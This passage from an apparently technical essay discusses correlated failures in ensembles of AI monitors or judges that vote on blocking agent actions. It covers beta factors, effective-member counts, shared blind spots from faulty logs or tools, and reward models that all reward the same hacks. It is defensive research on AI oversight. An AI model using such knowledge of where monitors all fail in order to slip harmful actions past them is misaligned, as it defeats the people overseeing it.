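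Designers of industrial safety systems allow for common-cause failure, in which several components fail for the same reason. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the ranges in an international safety standard as 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. Experience suggests higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and recommended 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment. An earlier handbook used 5% to 7%.

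Even a small beta factor has a large effect on an ensemble. If 10% of each member's misses are common to all five, the one-of-five rule misses 2% of harms instead of 0.03%. In Kohli's study, the average judge was wrong on about 32% of items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, so roughly 16% of a typical judge's errors were shared by all nine.

### What reduces shared errors

The table shows how several changes affected the effective number of members.

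| Change | Effective number before | Effective number after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic | 1.6 | 2.1 | Begin and colleagues |
| Replace ten copies with models from different families | 1.4 | 2.2 | Begin and colleagues |
| Keep only the best judge from each of seven families | 2.2 | 1.9 | Kohli |
| Add five small open models to six leading ones, general comparisons | 1.9 | 3.8 | Hossain and colleagues |
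| The same, safety comparisons | 2.0 | 3.1 | Hossain and colleagues |

Changing only the random seed does the least to stop members from making the same mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added a judge that differed from an existing one only in its fine-tuning seed, the effective number of judges rose by 0.11. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with reward models, separate pretraining worked better than changing the seed, but every member still rewarded some of the same hacks.

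Combining models from different developers is better than combining copies of one model, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. But the most correlated pair in Kohli's study, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

Mixing strong and weak models produced the largest increase in the table, but decisions improved much less. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety comparisons and from 90.0% to 91.5% on the general ones. Taking the maximum estimate could also add many false blocks because of the weaker models' mistakes.

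A designer can also choose models that produce their answers in different ways. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well the responses of 38 models compressed together, after allowing for length and the characters they used. Groups of five models chosen for low similarity by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method needs no labelled examples of harm.

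The evidence on how training methods affect correlation is mixed. Begin and colleagues found that direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the correlation between copies of a model from 0.56 to 0.80 at one size and from 0.47 to 0.75 at a larger one. Hossain and colleagues found that another preference-training method lowered the correlation by 0.02. But they compared judges built from three different models and trained them only briefly, so their result doesn't rule out a large effect on copies of the same model.

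Training the members on different data can't help when they all read the same faulty information about an action. If a log wrongly lists a folder as unused, five very different models may all approve deleting it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) examined this problem in groups where two of three reviewers had to agree. A shared fault, such as a bad observation or a broken tool, raised the failure rate on unsafe tasks from at most 1.3% to between 82% and 99.6%.

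Training members to disagree has less support. The diversified ensemble of An and colleagues scored well on robot tasks, but those scores don't show whether its members shared fewer errors. It is also easy to increase disagreement without removing any shared mistakes. Suppose five members' errors each have a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from an error they all share. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each estimate raises the effective number of members from 1.2 to 1.8, but raises the variance of the mean's error from 0.84 to 1.00.

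When Begin and colleagues made a model's answers more random, the effective number also rose, from 1.2 to 3.4, while accuracy fell from 71.2% to 61.9%. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers for a fifth of the examples so that the errors fell mainly on judges with a similar bias. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79% of the decisions with strong majorities were correct. A designer who uses the effective number as a training target should therefore also measure misses and false blocks.

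A check from outside the ensemble can catch harms that every member misses, provided it runs regardless of how the members vote. The check described earlier looked up a folder's recent use only when at least one member voted to block, so it would never run on a shared miss. If it also ran on deletions that every member approved, and caught 80% of the shared misses, the miss rate from the blind spot would fall from 10% to 2%.

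People could provide outside checks. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, and the nine models to 2.2 to 2.5 on the same datasets. The comparison favours people somewhat, because their own majority answers set the standard. Random human checks would also be slow to find shared misses. In the example with a million actions, the one-of-five rule allows about 903,000, of which 100 are harmful. Checking a random 1% of the allowed actions would take about 9,000 reviews and find one harmful action on average, so it makes more sense to concentrate reviews on irreversible actions.
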